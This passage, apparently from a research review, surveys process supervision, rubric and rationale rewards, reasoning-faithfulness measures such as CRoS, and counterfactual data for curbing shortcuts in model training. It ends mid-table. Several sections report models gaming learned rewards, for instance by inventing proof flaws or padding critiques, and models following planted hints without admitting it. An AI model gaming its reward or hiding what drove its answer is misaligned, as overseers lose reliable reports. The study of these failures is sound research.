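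A model can write a faulty step without taking a shortcut. In one published example, the model is asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2 and then by 2 again, but explains the last step by saying "there are 2 days in a day". The wording is nonsense, but the calculation uses the right numbers from the question.

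In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Their PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The PRM selected from many solutions generated by a model based on GPT-4, and its selections were correct on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's selections were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

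The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM to label them. Step labels worked best, followed by labels for whole solutions, then labels from checking the final answer. The large PRM's whole-solution labels were probably better than the final-answer check because they could reject a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

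Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision because they had too few step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a small amount of process supervision also did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. But they judged every chosen solution only by its final answer, so their results can't show how often the reasoning was sound. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, because the researchers deliberately looked for convincing wrong ones. The dataset therefore has relatively few right answers reached through bad reasoning, which is the failure that matters most here. They also used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver.

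### Miracle steps and rubrics

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a solver this way and directly examined right answers reached by unsound reasoning. They first trained Qwen3-4B with outcome rewards. Four annotators then sorted the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a number that might be zero. Another was numerical coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

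In a miracle step, the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. To find out where such results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. The model may have memorised some answers in pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed. The researchers acknowledge that this link is only a correlation. Allowing 64 guesses also makes this a lenient test of memorisation.

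Their remedy is a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of criteria for each problem and scores sample solutions against it from 0 to 10, and a small reward model learns to reproduce the scores. This model had an F1 score of 0.69 at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 0.38 for an existing PRM. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that are flagged with the share of flagged solutions that are flawed. Still, 17.6% of the solutions with right answers that the model gave full marks had flawed reasoning.

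The researchers then trained two copies of the model on the same 9,000 or so problems, changing only the reward. On the 2024 AIME problems, they measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted:

| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME problems with a right answer and accepted reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
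| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The share of solved problems that had at least one accepted solution rose from 46% to 75%, so the gain in accuracy alone does not explain the improvement in reasoning. Harmless errors became more common, possibly because the model wrote more steps and had more chances to make them.

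This is good evidence that rewarding the process can reduce shortcuts, but not that the rubrics themselves were responsible. Gemini is much stronger than the model in training, and its scores gave that model far more information than a right-or-wrong signal could. Mang and colleagues say they couldn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini's feedback, because having Gemini score every step directly would have cost too much. Gemini also judged the final results, although a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

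The experiment partly answers a question that *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises about scientific benchmarks. That paper conjectures that rewarding models for matching the final answer teaches them to guess and verify, because this earns more reward than giving up. It proposes penalising the process in training but includes no controlled training experiment.

### Judges with the right verdict and the wrong reasons

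Reward models can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Many now write out their reasons before choosing between two responses, so developers can apply process supervision to the reward model as well as to the model it scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), using preference data in which human raters had explained their choices.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human raters preferred response B, partly because response A exceeded the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The explanation from o3 included three of the raters' four reasons, but o3-mini's included none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, which it had apparently accepted without counting.

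The researchers split the human explanations into separate points and had another model match them to the judge's reasons, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge matched. For training, they used a version that gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the list:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}\times\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbb{I}(k).$$

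Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $|R_h|$ is the number of points the human raters made. $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of those points and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the raters made four points and only the judge's first and third reasons match. Its reward is then $(1+2/3)/4$, or about 0.42, if its verdict is right, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

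They trained one copy of the judge with this reward and another on the verdict alone:

| Judge | Agreement with human reasons | Same measure, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on the verdict alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Unlike many of the studies above, this one scored the judge before training, so it can show that training on the verdict alone made the judge's reasons worse. At first, the judge mostly cited specific evidence. Verdict-only training shifted it towards vague remarks such as "the code has a logical error" and general ones such as "Response B is more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Under the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared and 98.7% of reasons cited evidence. The two judges earned almost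 the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the change.

The combined reward also improved verdicts on other tests. A 30-billion-parameter judge's score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. When Wang and colleagues used each of the two judges to train a chatbot, the chatbot whose judge was trained on reasons scored clearly higher on a creative writing benchmark, at 69.1% compared with 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, the gain was only about two points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

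A judge that agrees with human reasons may still not be using them, because it could choose a verdict first and then list the points that raters tend to make. The trained judge scored only 1.4 points higher than the untrained one on creative writing, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the training data. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

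DeepSeek found a similar problem in models that judge mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with more reward for scores closer to an expert's. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. That gain may be overstated, because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

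They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gives itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of that self-assessment. Leaving out a check on the format, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately describes its flaws gets a reward of up to 0.24, but it gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. For a proof that scores 0.5, the reward is up to 0.62 if the model assesses the proof honestly and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect.

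Human experts graded the resulting model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human scored 90. The experts' grades show that the model hadn't simply learned to fool its own verifier. But the researchers didn't train the same model on final answers for comparison, and they used a lot of computing, with up to 64 separate checks of each candidate proof.

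### Correcting descriptions of images

An image description has no chain of reasoning to check, but raters can still mark the parts that are wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people rewrite only the false segments of about 1,400 responses from a vision-language model. Responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Each original and its corrected version formed a preference pair. The two versions had mostly the same wording, so the model could not easily use length or style to tell which was better.

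They trained the model with a form of DPO that gives the corrected words five times the weight of the unchanged ones. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, covers only false objects, which appeared in 33.6% of responses before training and 21.9% after. The share of responses with any kind of hallucination fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%, or about a quarter.

Much of this improvement came from fine-tuning on an ordinary set of questions about images, which reduced the rate to 65.1% before any training on the corrections. Standard DPO on the corrected pairs then brought it down to 57.5%, and the extra weight on corrected words removed only two more points, or about three of the 146 test responses.

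The corrections seem to be efficient labels. About 200 of them reduced hallucination roughly as much as 2,200 rankings of whole responses from another project. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole difference. The model's responses didn't become less informative, which suggests that it didn't only learn to say less. Blind training would show whether it learned to look more carefully or just to avoid mentioning objects that models often invent.

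### The checkers' own mistakes

Step labels help only if they are more reliable than judgements of whole answers, and people find steps hard to judge too. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, two raters checked solutions from the outcome-trained model with voting. Among solutions that reached the right answer, both raters found a fault in 7.9%, and at least one did in 31.7%. The 19.8% in the table is the average of those figures. The range for imitation was 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the exact numbers. The researchers also discarded about a fifth of their training labels because the raters disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

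OpenAI's labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of test problems before they could start. They also knew the correct final answer, which raters of medical advice or legal summaries usually don't. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed many statements that misrepresented the prompt, and dividing a response into steps wouldn't by itself make those statements easier to notice. But it would direct raters' attention to every statement, which they may not look at when they only have to pick a winner.

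One objection to process supervision is the human work it requires. When the right answer is known, checking a final answer takes almost no work, while labeling steps takes a lot. The objection is weaker when nobody knows the right answer. Lightman and colleagues argue that a labeler must then find a solution's first mistake to reject it, so marking that mistake adds little work.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), many developers avoid this expense by deriving step labels from outcomes. They have a model continue from a given step many times, then score the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. A line that states a memorised answer would score close to 1 when most continuations repeat it, so the original problem returns. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing PRMs usually do poorly on problems harder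 than those in the standard datasets.

A model can exploit a PRM, as it can any other learned reward. DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, *DeepSeek-R1* states that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for choosing among finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

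A model can learn to exploit rewards for its reasoning in simple ways. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, one judge model was rewarded for covering the points in human critiques and learned to produce too many points of its own. After the researchers changed the measure to discourage this, another judge learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward kept rising while its verdicts got worse. Chen and colleagues' theorem in favour of process rewards doesn't cover such cases.

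DeepSeek's later work on proofs suggests that exploitation is manageable for at least some tasks. As the proof writer improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labels entirely, and the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgements. Mang and colleagues, by contrast, kept their rubric model fixed and acknowledge that it could misjudge new but valid methods as the solver changed.

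### Steps that a program can check

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid many of these problems because they apply fixed rules instead of predicting what a rater would say. A proof that A implies "B implies A", for example, assumes A, then assumes B, and repeats A from the first line. It concludes that B implies A, and then that A implies "B implies A". The checker accepts each line only if a stated rule permits it. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, and a model that has guessed the conclusion still has to supply every step.

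*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a process reward model (PRM) as a learned judge that brings back, at the level of steps, the weaknesses that checking final answers had removed. It instead proposes checking each step of a program against rules derived from the step's declared input and output types.

These checks cover only what someone has written in a formal language. If a model translates the coach problem with 12 people getting on instead of 6, the checker will correctly certify that 30 + 12 = 42. The mistake is in the translation, where the model should have used the evidence. Charts and news articles often have no agreed formal version to check against. *LeanPRM* tries to extend the benefits to ordinary mathematical prose by training a verifier on Lean's checks of individual steps. These labels are cheaper and more objective, but the verifier is still a learned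 model that can make mistakes.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. When a model answers a question about a chart or a document, correct written steps are weaker evidence, because the model may not have used them to reach its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how frontier models solve problems.

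One response is to reward a model when its answer depends on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this with CIR, a measure that cuts the reasoning short and records how much the answer's probability changes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that such rewards encourage the wrong behaviour. A model that writes almost nothing useful is partly guessing, so its answer is likely to change wherever someone cuts the text.

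Their experiments with Gemma-3-4B support this. Reasoning averaged 1,890 tokens after outcome-only training and 316 after CIR was added to the reward. Only 30% of the CIR-trained model's responses explicitly derived the answer. Another model was rewarded when errors inserted into its reasoning changed its answer. That model corrected itself less often, presumably because catching the inserted errors lowered its reward.

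Yu, Chen and colleagues propose changing the order of the steps instead. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original reasoning $s$, and let $\tilde s^{(1)},\dots,\tilde s^{(M)}$ be scrambled versions of it. The score is

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\tilde s^{(j)}\big).$$

If scrambling the steps makes the answer much less likely, the score is high. The researchers used two scrambled versions of each response and gave this reward only to correct answers, ranking them against each other. The table compares models trained with different additions to the outcome reward. The second column covers cases in which a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, changed the model's answer:

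| Training | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Admits that the hint mattered | Sycophancy | Declines impossible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| With inserted errors | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| With scrambled steps (CRoS) | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% | 4.0% |

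The scrambling reward gave the best accuracy and the most honest accounts of hints, but also the most sycophancy and the fewest refusals. If the sycophancy column measures how often the model gave in to a hint, then by a rough calculation the model gave in without admitting it about 14% of the time with CRoS and 11% after outcome-only training. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore catch a larger share of the cases where the model gave in with CRoS, but miss more of them in total.

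The measure also shows only whether the order of the text matters to a frozen copy of the model from before training, because that copy calculates the probabilities. It does not show whether the model in training used the text to reach its answer. A model could score well by deciding on an answer first and then writing a well-ordered justification. Conversely, a solution that checks three independent cases may score low even if the model relied on all of them.

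The evidence that CRoS is less sensitive to irrelevant changes is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers inserted a sentence giving away the answer at different points in the reasoning, the CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, and the error-insertion score from 0.36 to 0.54. The CRoS range is narrower, but the two scores use different scales, and CRoS varied slightly more in relative terms.

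Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra sycophancy may be an unavoidable result of making answers depend more on written reasoning. A model that relies more on its written reasoning will also rely more on a false hint it has copied there.

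## Counterfactual data as a remedy

Counterfactual data changes the training examples so that a shortcut stops producing right answers. It doesn't change the training signal, unlike process supervision, which extends the signal to the steps behind an answer. Researchers make a counterfactual pair by copying an example and changing one fact that decides the answer, then use both versions. A model that ignores the changed fact can't get both right.

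### What a pair can detect

Ye and colleagues, whose blind-training experiments are described above, built pairs from plots of labelled points. One question reads, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In the first plot, that point is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second plot, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

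The grounding scores reported earlier were pair accuracies, which count a pair only if both answers are right. With $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}.$$

A model that always answers −1 gets 50% on the two K8 questions under ordinary scoring, but zero if it must get both right to earn credit. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question would still get both versions right a quarter of the time.

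Pairs also limit the reward a shortcut can get in training. A model that ignores the changed fact gives each answer the same probability in both versions. Because the two versions have different correct answers, the probabilities of those answers can't add up to more than 1, so the model's average accuracy over the pair can't exceed 50%. By the break-even rule for outcome rewards, reasoning that uses the fact will get more reward if it is right more than half the time.

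The same idea works for preferences. Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B, and someone then edits the source document so that B becomes the better response. A reward model that ignores the document scores A higher by the same margin $d$ both times, and its average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big].$$

The average loss is smallest at $d=0$, where it is about 0.69, and rises to about 1.13 at $d=2$. Training therefore pushes the margin towards zero unless the reward model learns to use the document. This assumes the two versions differ in nothing else that would help a model tell them apart.

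### Balanced photographs and edited text

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to questions about photographs. In their original dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and a model that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time. To balance the dataset, crowd workers looked for a similar photograph for which the same question had a different answer. Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced set, which suggests that they had been relying on the questions' wording.

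In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked workers to change film reviews just enough to reverse their verdicts, and to revise natural language inference examples in the same way. One neural classifier trained on the original reviews was right on about 79% of new original reviews but only about 56% of revised ones. Training on both kinds of review eliminated most of this gap.

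That test used revised reviews from the same workers, so a model could do well by learning how those workers edit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran a harder test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, training models on the revised inference data and evaluating them on other datasets. The models generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and did worse on some examples designed to be difficult.

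Joshi and He (2022) explained in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that editors tend to reverse labels in a few easy ways, and a model learns only the features they change. Suppose a label depends on two features, $a$ and $b$, and a classifier adds them up with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$. If editors always reverse the label by changing $a$, then $b$ is the same in both versions while the label is opposite. Any weight on $b$ helps with one version and hurts at least as much with the other, so training on these pairs pushes $w_b$ towards zero, even though $b$ is good evidence elsewhere.

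If editors create contradictions by inserting "not" and never change a number, the pairs give a model no reason to compare numbers. They may also worsen an existing artifact by adding more contradictions that contain "not". Joshi and He found both effects in real data. Counterfactual pairs therefore teach a model to use the facts that editors vary, but can make it neglect other facts.

### Contrasting images in preference training

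Standard preference pairs for vision-language models vary the response and keep the image fixed. In the mDPO study, Wang and colleagues had found that a small model improved about equally little with or without images in such training. Their remedy adds a second comparison that keeps the response fixed and varies the image. Let $q$ be the question, $y_w$ the chosen response, $m_w$ the original image and $m_l$ a damaged copy. The added loss is

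$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

This loss improves only if the chosen response becomes more likely with the original image than with the damaged one, relative to the reference model. If the model makes the response twice as likely with both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays the same.

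The loss resembles DPO but has a weaker justification. The prompt-only term that cancels in ordinary DPO should remain here because the two images make two different prompts, but the loss omits it. The loss is better understood as a useful way to encourage reliance on the image than as a model of preferences.

Wang and colleagues also added an anchor, a loss that discourages the model from making the chosen response less likely than it was before training. DPO can otherwise lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further. They tested the two additions separately on Bunny, the 3-billion-parameter model:

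| Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Responses with an absent object, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO with the image contrast | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image contrast did more than the anchor. Scores changed most on MMHalBench questions that assume something false about the image, where the average rose from 0.83 before training to 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. A model can't spot a false assumption about a picture from the question alone, so this is better evidence of grounding than a shorter caption would be. However, the score on questions about object attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

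Some of the drop in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%, so the model didn't just drop objects at random, but it may have learned to leave out the doubtful ones. Omission is a less likely explanation for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's improvement. The share of its responses that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.7% to 35.7%, while its coverage of real objects hardly changed, going from 51.8% to 52.4%.

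The results depended heavily on the choice of damaged image, and a random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best. With an unrelated image, 40.7% of responses on Object HalBench still mentioned an absent object, about the same as with no image contrast. An unrelated image is too easy to reject because the model can detect the mismatch with the response from the rough content of the scene alone.

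Even the best version does not produce a true counterfactual pair, because a crop removes evidence without changing the correct answer to a different one. Sometimes the chosen response may still be right for the crop. A model could also learn to recognise crops and become less willing to give a definite answer when it sees one. To show that the model reads the relevant detail, the second image would need to show, say, three people where the first shows four.

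### Plots that a model cannot answer blind

Ye and colleagues could make such changes exactly because a program drew their plots. It placed labelled points, worked out the answer, and then drew a second version with one fact changed. In a third of the pairs, the target point moved, as K8 did. In another third, a different point became the target. In the rest, the picture changed without affecting the answer, which discourages a model from assuming that any visible change alters the answer.

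Every training question identified a point only by a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". Half asked for a coordinate of that point and half for its label. The training set had 720 scenes, with two versions of each scene and two questions per version, for a total of 2,880 questions. The training plots contained 8 or 12 points, and the researchers reserved plots with 20 points for testing.

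Before training, they checked that the questions required the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each question 16 times without its image and was right in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%. They also wanted questions that the model could sometimes answer with the image, because GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses. If each response is right with probability $p$, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

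$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5.$$

At $p=0.5$ this is about 94%. At $p=0.003$, the average success rate without images, it is about 1.5%, so a model that can't see the plots almost never gets a correctness signal.

Training used an ordinary outcome-only reward, half for a correct answer and half for the right format. It scored each response separately, with no bonus for solving both twins. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so only the language model changed. On 20-point plots, accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% before training to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100.

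Those figures count each question separately. Pair accuracy, a stricter measure, also rose. Among 100 pairs of twins with different answers, the model solved both versions of 27 pairs before training, 59 after 30 steps and 79 after 100 steps. When the researchers replaced the test plots with gray images, the trained model got none of the 20-point questions right.

Two control runs show where the improvement came from. Both lasted 30 steps, so the fair comparison is with the 30-step result:

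| What the model saw in training | Average change on 20-point plots | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real plots | +32.1 points | 4 |
| Blank gray images | −3.3 points | 4 |
| Real plots with a written caption | +12.0 points | 3 |

Blind training had produced most of the gain on ordinary geometry problems at this model size, but it produced none here. This was nearly certain once the questions were unanswerable without the picture, because the blind model rarely received the reward for correct answers.

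The caption run is more informative because the model kept both the images and the reward. The researchers added a description of each plot to the prompt, written by a larger model that didn't know the question. From the description alone, a model could answer 58% of the training-type questions on 8-point plots and 44.5% on 12-point plots. The gain was nearly two thirds smaller than in the matching runs without captions. Even with captions at test time, the model scored 61.0% to 65.5% on the 20-point plots, below every run trained on plots alone.

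By step 30, the correctness reward had reached 97% to 99% with and without captions, so a developer watching the reward would have seen no difference. The reward was also a poor guide to when learning had finished, since in the main run it passed 97% by step 13, while accuracy on the denser plots kept improving until about step 75. Captions also made the questions easier from the start, leaving the model fewer mistakes to learn from, which may explain part of the caption effect.

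The skill carried over to some tasks but not others. In an older set of coordinate plots, where the question names the point, pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Ordinary geometry training had barely improved performance on this task. On marked plots in a different visual format, pair accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 70.7%, although there was plenty of room for improvement. This fits Joshi and He's account, in which a model learns to use the features that vary within the pairs and little else.

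### What the plots cost

Training on the constructed plots alone made the model worse at other things. Ye and colleagues mixed them with ordinary questions from ViRL39K, a public collection of questions about images, and kept the total amount of training fixed at 30 steps:

| Share of constructed questions | Finding the target, 20-point plots | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% |
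| None | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% |

The target scores come from a separate set of plots that the researchers used to track learning, which is why the untrained model starts at 47.0% here. Training with a one-third share of counterfactual data gave more than 80% of the full gain on these plots. It raised accuracy on ordinary questions by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.9 points for ordinary training alone.

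Almost all of the sharp fall in the last row comes from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 32.5%. The constructed questions had no answer options, so the model may have become worse at choosing among options without losing much of its ability to read images. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences between the two mixtures are not evidence that one is better.

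### Whether the reward is at fault

The plot experiments contradict the strong claim that outcome-only signals must reinforce shortcuts because they can't measure how a model reached its answer. The reward depended only on the finished answer and its format, yet the model became much better at using the evidence. Chen and colleagues' theorem about outcome rewards assumes that the real logic adds nothing once a model knows the shortcut, and counterfactual pairs make that assumption false.

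The evidence still supports the weaker claim that an outcome-only signal gives no protection when the data contains an easier route to the answer. The same reward accepted answers whether the model took them from captions or read them from the plot, and the model learned much less about plots as a result. Somebody therefore has to find and remove that route in advance. Ye and colleagues could do so because their program controlled every point on the plot.

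Their method hasn't been tried on photographs, which are much harder to work with. A developer would first have to measure how much each question depends on the image, and changing one fact in a photograph usually changes shadows, background or composition too. Goyal and colleagues avoided editing by searching for a similar real photograph, but even similar photographs differ in many ways.

The experiments also used answers that a program could check. With human raters, a pair helps only if the rater notices the changed fact. If a rater misses a changed date deep inside a long report and prefers the same fluent summary both times, the pair trains the reward model to ignore the date.

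### Adding pairs to reward-model training

Most work on preference data tries to stop reward models from favouring length, tone or formatting. The methods differ mainly in how much a developer must know about the shortcut.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assume only that an artifact depends on the responses alone, while real quality also depends on the prompt. For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts, which gives six responses in all. They label a response written for the prompt as better than any borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. This produces 14 new comparisons from each original pair.

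Eight of those comparisons set one of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one. Chosen and rejected responses appear equally often among the winners, and equally often among the losers, so an artifact typical of chosen responses no longer predicts the winner. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, it should win about half of the eight new ones. Across all nine comparisons that have a winner, that comes to roughly 51%. (The researchers then kept mainly the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model got wrong, which changes the exact figure.)

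Using this reward model for DPO reduced the average answer length from 2,416 characters to 1,723 and raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ties contributed very little, since the adjusted win rate was 51.7% without them.

Liu and colleagues go too far in stating that their added data removes any causal effect of the artifact on the preference. A reward model could first check whether a response is on topic and then, among on-topic responses, prefer the longer one. It would rank every on-topic response above every borrowed one and treat borrowed responses as equal, so it would satisfy all 14 new comparisons while still using length on the original pair. The shorter answers suggest that training didn't fully produce such a model, but the data doesn't rule it out. A grounded answer and a convincing guess are both on topic, so borrowed responses can't teach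 a reward model to separate them.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses a language model to list qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite a response to be better or worse in one of them. The developer doesn't have to name any shortcuts. The original and the rewrite are closer to a counterfactual pair, because a response with one fact made wrong differs from the original mainly in that fact.

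The rewriting can also change other things. For example, a clearer answer may be longer, so the reward model could learn to favor length along with clarity. To offset this, Crome also pairs the same two responses with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is the same expression as the average loss for a reversed preference above, so it pushes the score gap towards zero. The rule that checks the topic first would satisfy these ties too.

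In the main comparison, Crome raised accuracy more than Liu and colleagues' method did, especially on safety questions. It also kept an advantage when a weaker open model did the rewriting, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a strong rewriter. But Crome's accuracy fell by about a fifth between RewardBench and the altered inputs of *reWordBench*, compared with 21.5% for Liu and colleagues' method.

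Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, require the most knowledge. Their method, PRISM, adds no edited examples. Developers name the shortcuts they expect and measure each one, by counting characters for length or asking GPT-4o to score sycophancy from 0 to 10. The training loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2R.$$

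Here $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, and $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut scores and close to 0 when they differ a lot. The first term therefore requires a slightly wider gap on pairs where length and tone can't explain the preference. $R$ grows when rewards correlate with a shortcut score across a batch.

After this training, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on one benchmark. But a longer answer is sometimes better, so zero correlation isn't always the right target. The measured features also include helpfulness, which most people would want a reward model to favour. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, and five of the 12 other reward models compared did better.

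The newest of these methods turns the problem around and tries to reconstruct the prompt from the response. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. What the four have in common should reflect the prompt, while length and tone should vary. They trained a simple decoder to turn a numerical representation $u$ of the response into one, $x$, of the prompt. The error

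$$s(u,x)=\lVert \hat L u+\hat b-x\rVert^2$$

is small when the response reveals a lot about the prompt. The fitted values $\hat L$ and $\hat b$ define the decoder. During reward-model training, pairs count for more when the chosen response has the smaller error.

Like Liu and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but its theory assumes that the shortcut is independent of the prompt. Sycophancy often isn't, because flattering a user means agreeing with something in their prompt. The decoder picked an original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. In real preference pairs, it picked the chosen response over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is chance level. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds something raters' labels lack. But it also means that the score doesn't identify the better of two relevant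 answers, and they acknowledge that it may reward answers that are on topic but false. A response that simply repeats the question might score very well.

All four methods raised the average across RewardBench's four categories, compared with an ordinary reward model:

| Method | What developers must know about the shortcut | Ordinary reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed responses (RRM) | That it doesn't depend on the prompt | 80.6% | 84.2% |
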